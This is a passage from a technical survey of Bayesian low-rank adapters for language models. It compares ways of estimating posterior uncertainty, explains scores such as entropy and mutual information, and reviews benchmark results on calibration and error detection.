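The means and standard deviations come from variational inference, which picks the member of a simple family of distributions that lies closest to the posterior. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Nobody can compute the distance to the true posterior directly, but one can maximise a related quantity, the evidence lower bound (ELBO). Writing *q* for the approximate distribution,

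$$\mathrm{ELBO} = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log p(D \mid A, B)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(A)\,\|\,p(A)\right)$$

For a given *B*, the log evidence equals the ELBO plus the KL divergence from *q* to the posterior. The evidence doesn't depend on *q*, so raising the ELBO by changing *q* must bring *q* closer to the posterior. The first term rewards adapters that predict the training answers well. The second has a simple form when the prior on each entry of *A* is a Gaussian centred on zero with standard deviation *σ*<sub>*p*</sub>:

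$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_{ij}\left[\frac{M_{ij}^2 + \Omega_{ij}^2}{2\sigma_p^2} - \ln \Omega_{ij}\right] + \text{constant}$$

The logarithm stops the standard deviations from shrinking to zero, as they would if only the fit to the training data counted. The more that noise in an entry harms the predictions, the smaller its *Ω* becomes. For a single weight with an exactly parabolic log-likelihood, the best variance is 1/(*F* + *λ*), the same as in the Laplace approximation. When many weights are correlated, however, independent Gaussians tend to be too narrow.

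Each training step draws one set of *ε*, computes the loss on a batch of examples and passes the gradients back to *M*, *Ω* and *B*. Wang and colleagues also flip the signs of the noise at random for each example, so that the examples in a batch don't all share the same perturbation. At test time they draw ten versions of *A*, run the model with each and average the probabilities.

The entries of *A* are independent, but those of the full weight matrix are not, because *B* mixes them. The prior on the full matrix is centred on the pretrained weights, which is a sensible default for fine-tuning. But its spread depends on *B*, which is learned from the training data, so the distribution is not a prior in the strict Bayesian sense.

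A standard deviation for every entry of *A* adds about 40% to the number of trainable parameters. To avoid this, Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, move the randomness into a much smaller space. Their method, ScalaBL, places a vector *s* of *r* numbers between the two adapter matrices, where *r* is the rank:

$$W = W_0 + B\,\mathrm{diag}(s)\,A, \qquad s_k = \mu_k + \sigma_k\,\varepsilon_k$$

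A rank-8 adapter adds eight directions of change to a weight matrix, and each *s*<sub>*k*</sub> sets the strength of one of them. ScalaBL learns a mean and a standard deviation for each strength by maximising the ELBO, as BLoB does, and trains *A* and *B* as ordinary matrices. The prior on the strengths is a standard Gaussian. A strength of zero removes a direction, so this prior is also centred on the pretrained model.

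Samplawski and colleagues derived this form from earlier work that sampled in a small subspace and used a projection matrix to turn each sample into weights. A freely learned projection from *r* numbers to all the entries of *A* would need *r* times as many parameters as *A*. ScalaBL avoids this by using *A* and *B* as the projection. For a 7-billion-parameter model, it adds 912 parameters to standard LoRA, while BLoB adds about 1.6 million.

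The saving depends on the strong assumption that training found the right directions. ScalaBL can represent uncertainty only about how strongly to apply each one. It also makes predictions no faster than BLoB, since each sample still requires a full run of the model.

### Searching for the largest tolerable noise

Many people already have a trained adapter and would rather not train another. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows how to turn such an adapter into a distribution over weights using only forward passes of the model. The method adds Gaussian noise to the adapter's weights and searches for the largest amount that leaves its performance almost unchanged.

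The first step is to rewrite the adapter so that noise of one size has a consistent meaning. A singular value decomposition splits *B* into perpendicular directions *U*, their strengths *d* and a rotation *V*:

$$B = U\,\mathrm{diag}(d)\,V^{\top}, \qquad B' = U\,\mathrm{diag}(d), \qquad A' = V^{\top}A$$

The product *B′A′* equals *BA*, so the model's output doesn't change. Each entry in row *i* of *A′* then gets noise with standard deviation *σ*<sub>*q*</sub>/*d*<sub>*i*</sub>. Since *B′* multiplies that row by *d*<sub>*i*</sub>, the noise in the full weight matrix has standard deviation *σ*<sub>*q*</sub> in every direction the adapter can move. With *σ*<sub>*q*</sub> = 0.02, the noise in *A′* has standard deviation 0.002 for a direction of strength 10 and 0.01 for one of strength 2.

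All layers share the one number *σ*<sub>*q*</sub>. To find it, Shi and colleagues measure the loss on an "anchor" set of examples and solve

$$\max\ \sigma_q \quad \text{such that} \quad \left|\,\mathrm{loss}(\sigma_q) - \mathrm{loss}(0)\,\right| \le \epsilon$$

by binary search. Their default tolerance *ε* is 0.3% of the original negative log-likelihood, so a loss of 0.500 may rise to 0.5015. In their timing runs, 500 training examples and at most five rounds of search were enough. The anchor set doesn't need labels, because the answers of the original model can serve in their place. Predictions again average ten samples.

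The amount of noise a model can withstand depends on the shape of its loss and on a tolerance chosen by hand, so it isn't obvious that the resulting distribution is a posterior. Shi and colleagues prove a theorem relating it to variational inference with a weight *β* on the KL term and a wide Gaussian prior centred on the trained weights. In that setting, more noise raises the loss but brings the distribution closer to the prior, and the best *σ*<sub>*q*</sub> balances the two. If the loss curves upward as *σ*<sub>*q*</sub> grows from zero, then for every *β* there is some tolerance at which the search stops at exactly this *σ*<sub>*q*</sub>. When *β* is one over the number of training examples, the result is ordinary variational inference.

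The theorem shows that a suitable tolerance exists, but not that it is 0.3%. A fixed percentage corresponds to a different *β* for each adapter and dataset, and Shi and colleagues note that an overfitted adapter can take a larger tolerance. The prior is also unusual because it is centred on the trained weights, so the method assumes their location and estimates only the spread.

The search also loses information about how curvature differs between directions, which Laplace-LoRA keeps. For small noise around a minimum, the average rise in loss is about *σ*<sub>*q*</sub><sup>2</sup>/2 times the sum of the curvatures in the adapter's directions. A few directions with high curvature can therefore keep the noise small in every direction, including those that the training data hardly constrain.

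### Dropout and ensembles

Monte Carlo dropout, which Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016, is the easiest approximation to set up. Dropout is a common training technique that sets a random share *p* of a layer's inputs to zero and divides the others by 1 − *p* to keep the average the same. Developers normally turn it off after training. Gal and Ghahramani showed that leaving it on amounts to a form of variational inference, in which each random pattern of zeros acts as a posterior sample. For an adapter, developers usually train with *p* = 0.1, run the model ten times with dropout on, and average the probabilities.

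Monte Carlo dropout requires no extra parameters and no change to the training code, but the amount of noise it adds depends little on the data. At a dropout rate of *p*, an input of size *a* has a variance of *a*<sup>2</sup>*p*/(1 − *p*), so at *p* = 0.1 its standard deviation is a third of its size. That ratio is the same after a hundred training examples as after a hundred thousand, whereas a true posterior would narrow with more data.

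To build an ensemble, one trains several adapters on the same data with different random seeds and treats each as a posterior sample. Ensembles are among the most demanding methods because training time and storage grow with the number of adapters. Yang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues each stopped at three. Yang and colleagues also tried a substitute that needs only one training run, averaging the last three checkpoints from that run.

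Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) write in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, a benchmark of these methods, that an ensemble in principle samples from the true posterior. That seems too strong, because training moves towards good solutions, and nothing in the procedure makes it reach each region in proportion to its posterior probability. An ensemble can still include solutions that lie far apart, which a single Gaussian around one adapter cannot. But its members may not differ much, since they share the frozen weights and all start with *B* at zero.

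The method of combining the members' predictions also matters. The benchmark averages their probabilities, as the Bayesian formula requires, but Wang and colleagues averaged logits. If one member gives an answer a probability of 99% and another gives it 40%, the average probability is about 70%. Averaging the logits gives 89%, so one very confident member can outweigh a less confident one.

### Changing the form of the noise

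Two methods from 2026 depart from fixed Gaussian noise on one adapter matrix. Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian-LoRA*, make both *A* and *B* random. A small matrix *U*, 9 by 9 in their main experiments, controls the distribution of each:

$$A = T_r\,U\,T_c + \text{noise}$$

*U* first passes through a normalizing flow, a learned invertible function that turns a Gaussian into other distributions. The posterior can therefore be skewed, for example, which none of the Gaussian methods allows. The learned matrices *T*<sub>*r*</sub> and *T*<sub>*c*</sub> then expand the transformed *U* to the size of *A*. *B* has its own *U* and its own pair of matrices. Training again maximises an ELBO. If the distribution of *U* shrinks to a point and the added noise vanishes, the result is an ordinary LoRA update.

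Coscia, Löwe and Welling (2026), in *BaLoRA*, let the amount of noise depend on the input *x*. Each entry *θ*<sub>*ij*</sub> of the trained matrix *A* becomes

$$\omega_{ij} = \theta_{ij}\left(1 + \sqrt{\alpha(x)}\,\varepsilon_{ij}\right)$$

where *α(x)* is the output of a small additional network. The prior resembles dropout, and the penalty for departing from it is lowest when *α* equals *p*/(1 − *p*), the same relative variance as before. For any one layer, the noise in all the entries of *A* has the same effect as *r* random numbers added after *A* and before *B*, so there is no need to draw a whole random matrix.

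A weight posterior depends on the training data and stays the same for every question, but BaLoRA's distribution widens and narrows with the question, so its samples no longer represent a fixed group of plausible models. The network that produces *α(x)* could also learn to add noise wherever the training answers were inconsistent, which would mix aleatoric uncertainty into a spread that readers might take for epistemic.

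### Choosing a method and its settings

The table compares the methods for a rank-8 adapter (65,536 weights) on one 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix.

| Method | What varies | What sets the spread | Extra numbers | Work per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace-LoRA | All of *A* and *B* | Curvature and prior precision | About 82,000 | One run plus derivatives of each logit |
| BLoB | Entries of *A* | Learned with the adapter | 32,768 | One run per sample |
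| ScalaBL | Eight strengths | Learned with the adapter | 16 | One run per sample |
| Training-Free Bayesianization | Entries of *A′* | Tolerance on the anchor set | One for the whole model | One run per sample |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Inputs to the adapter | Dropout rate | None | One run per sample |
| Ensemble of three | Whole adapters | Random seeds and data order | 131,072 | Three runs |

Most experiments put adapters on the output layer and on the query and value matrices of every attention layer (the layers that combine information from different tokens). Making only the output layer random takes less compute, because the rest of the model gives the same results for every sample and needs to run only once per question. But such a posterior captures uncertainty only about how to turn the model's final internal features into an answer, not about the features themselves. Yang and colleagues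 tested a last-layer version of Laplace-LoRA. With the prior tuned on training data alone, it helped on some datasets and did little on others.

The prior is usually a standard Gaussian by default, but it deserves more attention because it largely determines the posterior's spread where data are scarce. In BLoB, the prior's standard deviation trades accuracy against calibration, and the weight on the KL term has a similar effect. In ScalaBL, Samplawski and colleagues let that weight rise to 0.1, and their algorithm as written averages the loss over examples. With such a loss, strict variational inference would use a weight of one over the number of training examples, or about 0.0016 for their smallest dataset of 640. On paper, then, ScalaBL can hold its posterior much closer to the prior than Bayes' rule would. A practitioner should tune all such settings and check them on held-out answers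 where possible. The adapter's rank seems less critical, since it had only a minor effect in the 2026 benchmark by Samplawski and colleagues.

Ten samples is a convention, which Wang and colleagues chose to balance quality against computation. Whether ten is enough depends on how much the samples disagree on a given question. For the four invented posterior samples in the Kežmarok example, the probabilities of "Poprad" have a standard deviation of about 0.43. With ten samples from such a posterior, the average would have a standard error of 0.13, and reducing it to 0.04 would take about a hundred samples. When the samples agree, a few are enough. Laplace-LoRA has an advantage here because, once it has the distribution of the logits, drawing a thousand samples takes almost no computation.

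The choice between estimating the posterior during training and estimating it afterwards often depends on what is available. For an adapter that somebody else trained and released, Training-Free Bayesianization needs only some typical questions. Laplace-LoRA needs the training questions but not their answers, because the Fisher matrix uses the model's own predictions and the likelihood of the training answers doesn't change with *λ*. BLoB and ScalaBL require a new training run, so they make more sense for someone who is about to fine-tune anyway. The two approaches can also be combined. Shi and colleagues kept the means that BLoB had learned but replaced its standard deviations with ones from their own search.

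Someone who has a labelled validation set and wants only a well-calibrated classifier may not need to approximate a posterior. The benchmark's recommendation in that case is temperature scaling, which is simpler but leaves the user with only one model, so there are no posterior samples to compare.

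## Turning posterior samples into an uncertainty for one answer

Suppose a developer puts the same multiple-choice question to ten posterior samples. Each sample gives a probability for every option, and the developer must reduce these ten sets of probabilities to an uncertainty score. Gillis and Trappenberg treat the choice of score as largely separate from the choice of how to obtain the samples, because most scores depend only on the samples' predictions.

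### Entropy and mutual information

Write *p*<sub>*s*</sub>(*y*) for the probability that sample *s* gives to option *y*, and *p̄*(*y*) for the average over all *S* samples. The entropy of this averaged prediction is known as predictive entropy:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_y \bar p(y)\log_2 \bar p(y)$$

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. An even split between two options has an entropy of 1 bit, an even split between four has 2 bits, and certainty has 0 bits. Predictive entropy measures total uncertainty.

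Applying the same formula to each sample separately and averaging the results gives the mean entropy, the usual estimate of aleatoric uncertainty. Subtracting it from the predictive entropy leaves the mutual information, the usual estimate of epistemic uncertainty:

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} H(p_s) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathrm{KL}(p_s \,\|\, \bar p)$$

The right-hand side measures how far the samples' predictions diverge, on average, from their mean prediction. It is never negative, and it is zero only when all the samples make the same prediction. Mutual information also measures how much we would expect to learn about which sample is right if we were told the correct answer. Neil Houlsby and colleagues used it in 2011 to choose which examples to label next, in a method called Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD).

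The four invented samples in the Kežmarok example average to an even split, so the predictive entropy is 1 bit. The mean entropy is 0.38 bits and the mutual information is 0.62 bits. For "Name a river in Slovakia", the predictive entropy is also 1 bit, but the mutual information is less than 0.001 bits.

### Three cases with two options

More extreme numbers show what each score responds to.

| Predictions of the samples | Predictive entropy | Mean entropy | Mutual information | Variance of the probability |
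|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Half 99/1, half 1/99 | 1 bit | 0.08 bits | 0.92 bits | 0.24 |
| All 99% on the same wrong option | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 | 0 |

Mutual information, unlike predictive entropy, distinguishes samples that each spread probability across the options from samples that each put high probability on different options. But it is zero when every sample gives 99% to the same wrong option, so zero mutual information doesn't mean the answer is correct.

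Disagreement is therefore not a probability of error. It is zero whenever the samples all give the same probabilities, whether they share a correct answer, share a mistake, or each give two options equal probability. A disagreement of 0.92 bits also doesn't mean a 92% chance of error. If the samples' average gives two options equal probability, a well-calibrated guess is wrong half the time. Even a mapping from scores to error rates, fitted on graded answers, can't correct for shared mistakes, because a question that every sample gets wrong can have the same scores as an easy one that every sample gets right.

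Balabanov and Linander (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Fine-Tuned LLMs Using LoRA Ensembles*, use entropy and mutual information to sort questions into three groups: "known-certain" if both are low, "known-uncertain" if only entropy is high, and "unknown" if both are high. A question is still "known-certain" if every ensemble member confidently gives the same wrong answer, because neither measure checks whether answers are correct.

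They fine-tuned five adapters for Mistral-7B on common-sense questions. To keep the entropies meaningful, they reduced the model's 32,000 possible tokens to six outcomes: the five answer letters and one for everything else. When the adapters had overfitted, almost all their wrong answers to new common-sense questions had high mutual information. On science and mathematics questions from another test, however, many wrong answers had high entropy but low mutual information, so a filter based on mutual information alone would have missed them.

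### Variance, and the effect of few samples

The variance of an answer's probability across samples is simpler to compute. It also belongs to a particular answer, whereas entropy and mutual information describe the whole question and are the same whichever option the model picks. For two options and small differences between samples, the two measures of disagreement are closely related:

$$I \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{2\ln 2\;\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

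The denominator makes mutual information more sensitive near 0 and 1. If half the samples give an answer a probability of 45% and half give it 55%, the variance is 0.0025 and the mutual information is 0.007 bits. If the probabilities are 1% and 11% instead, the variance is the same but the mutual information is five times as large. This seems reasonable, since an answer being eleven times as likely under one model as under another matters more than a ten-point shift around an even split.

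The variance of the logits is even more sensitive to small differences between extreme probabilities. Two samples that give an answer probabilities of 99.9% and 99.99% differ by 2.3 in log-odds, even though they agree for most practical purposes. Raw logits can also differ between samples by a constant that doesn't affect the probabilities, so differences between logits are safer to use.

All these measures come out too low when the number of samples, *S*, is small. Two samples capture on average half of the disagreement, and five capture four fifths. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, multiply their measure by *S*/(*S* − 1), which is approximately right for independent samples with similar predictions. Mutual information also can't exceed log<sub>2</sub> *S*, so with two samples it is at most 1 bit, however many options there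 are. Comparing two posterior methods fairly therefore requires the same number of samples from each, or a correction.

### From multiple choice to free text

A free-text reply has no fixed list of options, but each of its tokens does: the vocabulary. The samples don't need to write anything themselves. Each one reads the question and the finished reply and, in a single run, gives its probabilities for the next token at every position. The formulas above then yield a mutual information *I*<sub>*t*</sub> for each token, and adding these up gives a score for the reply:

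$$U(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} I_t$$

Summing the samples' disagreement over tokens tends to give longer replies higher uncertainty scores. A 10-token reply with 0.1 bits of disagreement per token scores 1 bit, while a 200-token reply with 0.02 bits per token scores 4. Averaging over tokens gives the shorter reply the higher score, but it dilutes disagreement concentrated in a few tokens. If the samples agree everywhere in a 300-token solution except at one digit, where they disagree by 0.9 bits, the average is only 0.003 bits per token.

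Posterior samples that agree on an answer can still word it differently, which can raise the mutual information. Suppose half the samples give 99% to starting with "Poprad" and the other half give 99% to starting with "The", as in "The Poprad". All the samples would name the same river, but the mutual information at the first token is about 0.92 bits, as high as for a real contradiction. To avoid this, one can generate several replies from each posterior sample, group them by meaning and apply the formulas to the groups. This extends semantic entropy, which researchers compute from one model's repeated replies. With ten samples and ten replies each, scoring one answer requires generating a hundred replies.

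Mistakes can also be hard to detect in long replies. Once the text contains a wrong intermediate result, every sample conditions on it, and their predictions for the steps that follow from it may all be similar. The predictions then differ only where the mistake first occurred, if at all.

### TokUR: adding noise to the whole model

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *TokUR*, apply per-token scores to mathematical reasoning. Their method needs neither an adapter nor any training. It perturbs the attention layers' query and key matrices, which determine how strongly each token draws on the others. For each such matrix *W*<sub>0</sub>, a singular value decomposition finds the eight strongest output directions, *U′*, and the method adds random noise along them:

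$$W = W_0 + U'\varepsilon^{\top}, \qquad \varepsilon_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_q^2)$$

In TokUR, the unperturbed model generates the reply. Two noisy copies of the model are enough to compute each token's total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and TokUR sums each of these three values over the reply.

Zhang and colleagues describe the noisy copies as samples from an approximate posterior, but the noise has the same standard deviation, 0.1, no matter how much the training data constrains a weight. They chose this value by experiment, because above about 0.2 uncertainty rose sharply and the scores became less useful. TokUR is probably better described as measuring how sensitive a reply is to small changes in the weights.

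They also prove that, on average over sampled replies, the sum equals the uncertainty of the question as a whole. The proof assumes that the model draws new weights for every token. If one posterior sample generated the entire reply, the reply could reveal at most which sample that was, so with two samples the mutual information could not exceed 1 bit. The sum has no such limit and keeps growing with length. In a test of choosing among candidate solutions, drawing new weights for every token worked better than drawing them once per reply, which supports using the sum as a practical score.

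Generating replies at a higher temperature clearly increased the aleatoric part of the uncertainty but left the epistemic part almost unchanged. In individual solutions, the uncertainty often peaked where the model made an error, such as writing 7200 − 9600 instead of 9600 − 7200.

As a way to detect wrong solutions, TokUR looks strong at first. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH500, a set of competition problems, the epistemic score reached an AUROC of 0.83, against 0.55 for the reply's average log-probability. But this compares a sum with an average. Zhang and colleagues also report both versions of each score, and for Llama 3.2 1B on the same problems the AUROCs are:

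| Score | Averaged over tokens | Summed over tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TokUR, total uncertainty | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| TokUR, epistemic uncertainty | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| Log-probability | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Length alone, shorter is better | – | 0.76 |

Most of the apparent gain comes from length. Longer solutions are more often wrong, probably because harder problems take more steps, and this helps any summed score. For the 8B model, the epistemic score was 0.015 better than the summed log-probability on MATH500 and 0.017 worse on GSM8K, a set of easier school problems.

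The noise does seem to help when length doesn't affect the score. In one experiment, the 8B model wrote 256 solutions to each MATH500 problem, and the final answer was a majority vote among the tenth with the best average score per token. Accuracy was 65.3% with the epistemic score and 64.1% with log-probability, a gain only slightly larger than the variation between runs.

Results outside mathematics are mixed. On three kinds of logic puzzle, the epistemic score had AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.71, while four baselines, which were again averages, were near or below chance. On FactScore, which breaks a text into individual facts and checks each one, 52% of the facts were correct across all the texts. Keeping the half of the texts with the lowest aleatoric uncertainty raised that to 62%, but keeping the half with the lowest epistemic uncertainty lowered it to 45%.

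### Estimating disagreement from small draft models

Running several noisy copies of a large model is expensive. Park, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation*, replace them with small draft models of the kind that already speed up text generation. There, a draft model proposes several tokens ahead and the large target model checks them in one run. Writing *q*<sub>*k*</sub> for the prediction of draft *k*, *q̄* for the drafts' average and *p*<sub>*T*</sub> for the average over the target's posterior samples, their estimate is

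$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,p_T) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{KL}(q_k\,\|\,\bar q) + \mathrm{KL}(\bar q\,\|\,p_T)$$

The first term on the right is the mutual information among the drafts. The second measures how far the drafts as a group are from the target.

This second term can count a draft's limitations as the target's uncertainty. If every posterior sample of the target gives an option 99% and every draft gives it 80%, the target has no epistemic uncertainty and the drafts don't disagree, yet the estimate is 0.62 bits. The method assumes that the drafts vary around the target as the target's own posterior samples would.

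Park and colleagues tried to make that assumption more realistic through training. They used Llama 3.1 8B to write four solutions to each GSM8K problem, then trained six 3B draft models on separate parts of this data so that they would not all learn the same thing. To approximate *p*<sub>*T*</sub>, they trained another model to imitate a target model whose weights received fresh noise at each step. Because the target keeps changing, the other model fits it best by matching its average prediction.

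Compared with untrained drafts, this reduced the root-mean-square error of the estimated disagreement from 0.33 to 0.20 and raised its rank correlation with the target's disagreement from 0.88 to 0.92. However, the "true" disagreement came from three copies of the target with random noise added to their weights. The result therefore shows that drafts can imitate TokUR-style noise injection, which may or may not resemble the real posterior.

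For detecting wrong answers, the trained drafts had an AUROC of 0.784, TokUR 0.782 and the untrained drafts 0.785. So training made the estimate more faithful but no better at finding errors. It did improve calibration, with an ECE of 0.058 for trained drafts and 0.076 for untrained ones after a fitted mapping to probabilities.

The amount of compute saved depends on the size of the draft models. Park and colleagues give the compute with 3B drafts as 0.75 times TokUR's in one table and 1.08 times in another. Parameter counts support the higher figure, since six runs of a 3B model and one of an 8B model involve 26 billion parameters, against 24 billion for three runs of the 8B model. With 1B drafts, the compute fell to 0.58 times TokUR's, and the AUROC was 0.778.

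### Does mutual information measure epistemic uncertainty?

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, argue that mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. Suppose a model has no information about a yes-or-no question, so that every probability of "yes" from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Mutual information is then only 0.28 bits, and the remaining 0.72 bits count as aleatoric. If the model instead has enough information to rule out every probability except 0 and 1, and these two are equally plausible, mutual information reaches its maximum of 1 bit, even though the model has more information than before.

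They also object to using subtraction to split total uncertainty into epistemic and aleatoric parts. They argue that total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum before any learning. If both have the same scale, subtracting one from the other leaves no aleatoric uncertainty, even when the question is about a fair coin. The mean entropy is only an estimate of how random the world is, based on the current samples, and it may rest on poor information.

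Wimmer and colleagues trained image classifiers on between 1% and 100% of two datasets, using ensembles and Laplace approximations. The real randomness in the images stayed the same, but the estimated aleatoric uncertainty fell as the training data grew in three of the four combinations of dataset and method. The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depended on the posterior method. When the test images contained a kind of shape absent from training, the Laplace approximation classed almost all of the added uncertainty as epistemic, while the ensemble divided it between the two.

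*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) gives a more favourable reading of mutual information, as an estimate of how much the model's predictive entropy would fall with unlimited further data. If the posterior is split evenly between "certainly yes" and "certainly no", a single observation would settle the answer, so a full bit is correct. If the posterior instead treats every probability of "yes" as plausible, some randomness is likely to remain, so the expected fall is smaller. The estimate depends on the model's posterior, however, and can differ substantially from the actual fall. In the paper's setups, mutual information predicted the fall less accurately than predictive entropy did, but was still better for choosing training data.

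Other researchers keep the samples and change the formula. *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) treats mutual information as only one part of epistemic uncertainty and derives alternatives, including the average divergence between pairs of samples. This equals the mutual information plus the average divergence from the averaged prediction to each sample. For samples split evenly between 99/1 and 1/99, the pairwise average is 3.2 bits, while the mutual information is 0.92 bits. Pairwise divergence has no upper limit, so a few very confident samples can dominate the average.

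Ravanbakhsh and colleagues start from prediction loss, the negative log-probability of the correct answer. They combine the samples by averaging their logits, and define the "spread" as the samples' average loss minus the combined prediction's loss. Apart from any real randomness, the combined prediction's loss is epistemic uncertainty that the ensemble can't detect. With two options, if half the samples give 99% to one and half give 99% to the other, the average loss is 3.3 bits and the combined prediction's loss is 1 bit, so the spread is 2.3 bits. If all the samples give 99% to the same wrong option, both losses are 6.6 bits and the spread is zero.

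The same argument gives reason to doubt that the mean entropy is aleatoric. Suppose every posterior sample splits its probability evenly between Poprad and Hornád because none of them has learned which river runs through Kežmarok. The mutual information is zero, so the whole bit of entropy counts as aleatoric, even though the answer is in an encyclopedia. Pairwise divergence and spread have the same problem, because they are also zero whenever the samples give the same probabilities.

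## How well posterior uncertainty tracks error, and what it misses

Most tests of adapter posteriors use multiple-choice questions and compare the samples' average prediction with that of an ordinary adapter. Researchers usually report ECE and NLL, which here is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct option. Overconfident models often have a worse (higher) NLL than a model that gives every option the same probability, which would score ln 2 = 0.69 with two options and ln 4 = 1.39 with four.

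### Laplace-LoRA on Llama 2

Yang and colleagues tested Laplace-LoRA on Llama 2 7B in 2023. They fine-tuned the model on six sets of commonsense and reading-comprehension questions, each with fewer than 10,000 training examples. The table shows results for two of the six sets after 5,000 training steps. In Winogrande-small, the model chooses which of two names or nouns fills a blank in a sentence. OpenBookQA contains elementary science questions with four options.

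| Method | Winogrande-small, ECE | Winogrande-small, NLL | OpenBookQA, ECE | OpenBookQA, NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 0.312 | 3.15 | 0.161 | 0.99 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.294 | 2.81 | 0.150 | 0.95 |
| Average of last three checkpoints | 0.297 | 2.58 | 0.124 | 0.76 |
| Ensemble of three adapters | 0.247 | 2.46 | 0.133 | 0.87 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.021 | 0.60 | 0.064 | 0.65 |

Accuracy hardly differed between methods, at 67–68% on Winogrande-small and about 79% on OpenBookQA. On Winogrande, the ordinary adapter averaged about 99% confidence but got a third of the questions wrong, so its NLL was more than four times that of a coin flip. Over 5,000 training steps of four examples each, the model saw each of the 640 training questions about 31 times, which is probably enough to memorise them.

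Laplace-LoRA removed nearly all of this overconfidence, but the low ECE doesn't show that it lowered confidence more on the questions the model got wrong. Giving every answer 67% confidence, the model's overall accuracy, would produce an NLL of 0.63, only slightly worse than Laplace-LoRA's 0.60. So almost all of the improvement on Winogrande-small came from lowering confidence overall, and very little from telling right answers from wrong ones.

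The gains were smaller where the ordinary adapter was already well calibrated. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, Laplace-LoRA lowered ECE from 0.040 to 0.021. Averaging the last three checkpoints did better, with an ECE of 0.012.

In a second experiment, Yang and colleagues compared Laplace-LoRA with temperature scaling, tuning both on a held-out fifth of each training set. Averaged over the six datasets, the ordinary adapter had an ECE of 0.180 and an NLL of 1.42. Temperature scaling reduced these to 0.064 and 0.60, and Laplace-LoRA to 0.048 and 0.57. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, therefore achieved about 97% of Laplace-LoRA's reduction in NLL.

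Yang and colleagues also tested the OpenBookQA adapters on MMLU exam questions in computer science, engineering, law and health. ECE was 0.34 to 0.38 for the ordinary adapter, 0.30 to 0.33 for the ensemble and 0.16 to 0.26 for Laplace-LoRA. Despite its lower ECE, Laplace-LoRA still had an NLL of 1.50 to 1.74 on engineering, law and health, which is worse than giving every option 25%. This is probably because most of the model's information about law is in its frozen weights, which an adapter posterior treats as certain.

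### All the methods on one benchmark

Papers that introduce a method tend to report results in its favour. Shi and colleagues, for example, write that their method, Training-Free Bayesianization, performs better overall than earlier Bayesian adapters. Bayesian Adaptation Gym, which Samplawski and colleagues released in June 2026, runs the main methods under the same conditions. Four of its five authors also developed ScalaBL, so it isn't entirely independent.

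Samplawski and colleagues used Qwen3 text models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and Qwen3-VL models, which also read images, with 2 to 8 billion. All the adapters had rank 8 and trained for 5,000 steps. Each sampling method averaged ten samples per prediction, and the ensemble contained ten separately trained adapters. The results are averages over four random seeds. They took each method's settings from its original code, which put methods that need retuning for a new model at a disadvantage.

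Among the newer methods, BLoB and ScalaBL improved calibration the most. For the 8B text model on Winogrande-small, BLoB reduced ECE from the ordinary adapter's 0.227 to 0.108, and ScalaBL reduced it to 0.125. Training-Free Bayesianization reached only 0.199, no better than the ensemble's 0.198. The order was the same on the ARC-Challenge science questions, where ECE was 0.079 for the ordinary adapter, 0.030 for BLoB, 0.036 for ScalaBL and 0.065 for Training-Free Bayesianization. These results don't support Shi and colleagues' claim about Training-Free Bayesianization, at least for ordinary adapters at the default tolerance. The benchmark did not test the method on the means that BLoB learns.

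### How the gains depend on training data

Winogrande has training sets of several sizes and one shared test set. The table gives the 8B model's NLL for four of these training sets, after training on each one separately.

| Method | 160 examples | 640 | 2,558 | 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 3.03 | 2.61 | 1.42 | 0.36 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.99 | 2.37 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| Ensemble of ten | 2.54 | 1.80 | 0.74 | 0.36 |
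| Training-Free Bayesianization | 2.06 | 1.87 | 0.99 | 0.36 |
| ScalaBL | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| BLoB | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Same confidence for every answer | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.41 |

The bottom row, which is not part of the benchmark, shows the NLL when every answer has a confidence equal to the ordinary adapter's accuracy. That accuracy rose from 72% to 86% as the training set grew.

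Samplawski and colleagues conclude that Bayesian adapters are most useful when training data are scarce, because all the methods perform similarly with 10,234 examples. At that size, ScalaBL was less accurate than the ordinary adapter (82.5% against 85.9%). Calibration still differed somewhat, with an ECE of 0.053 for the ordinary adapter, 0.035 for BLoB and 0.023 for ScalaBL.

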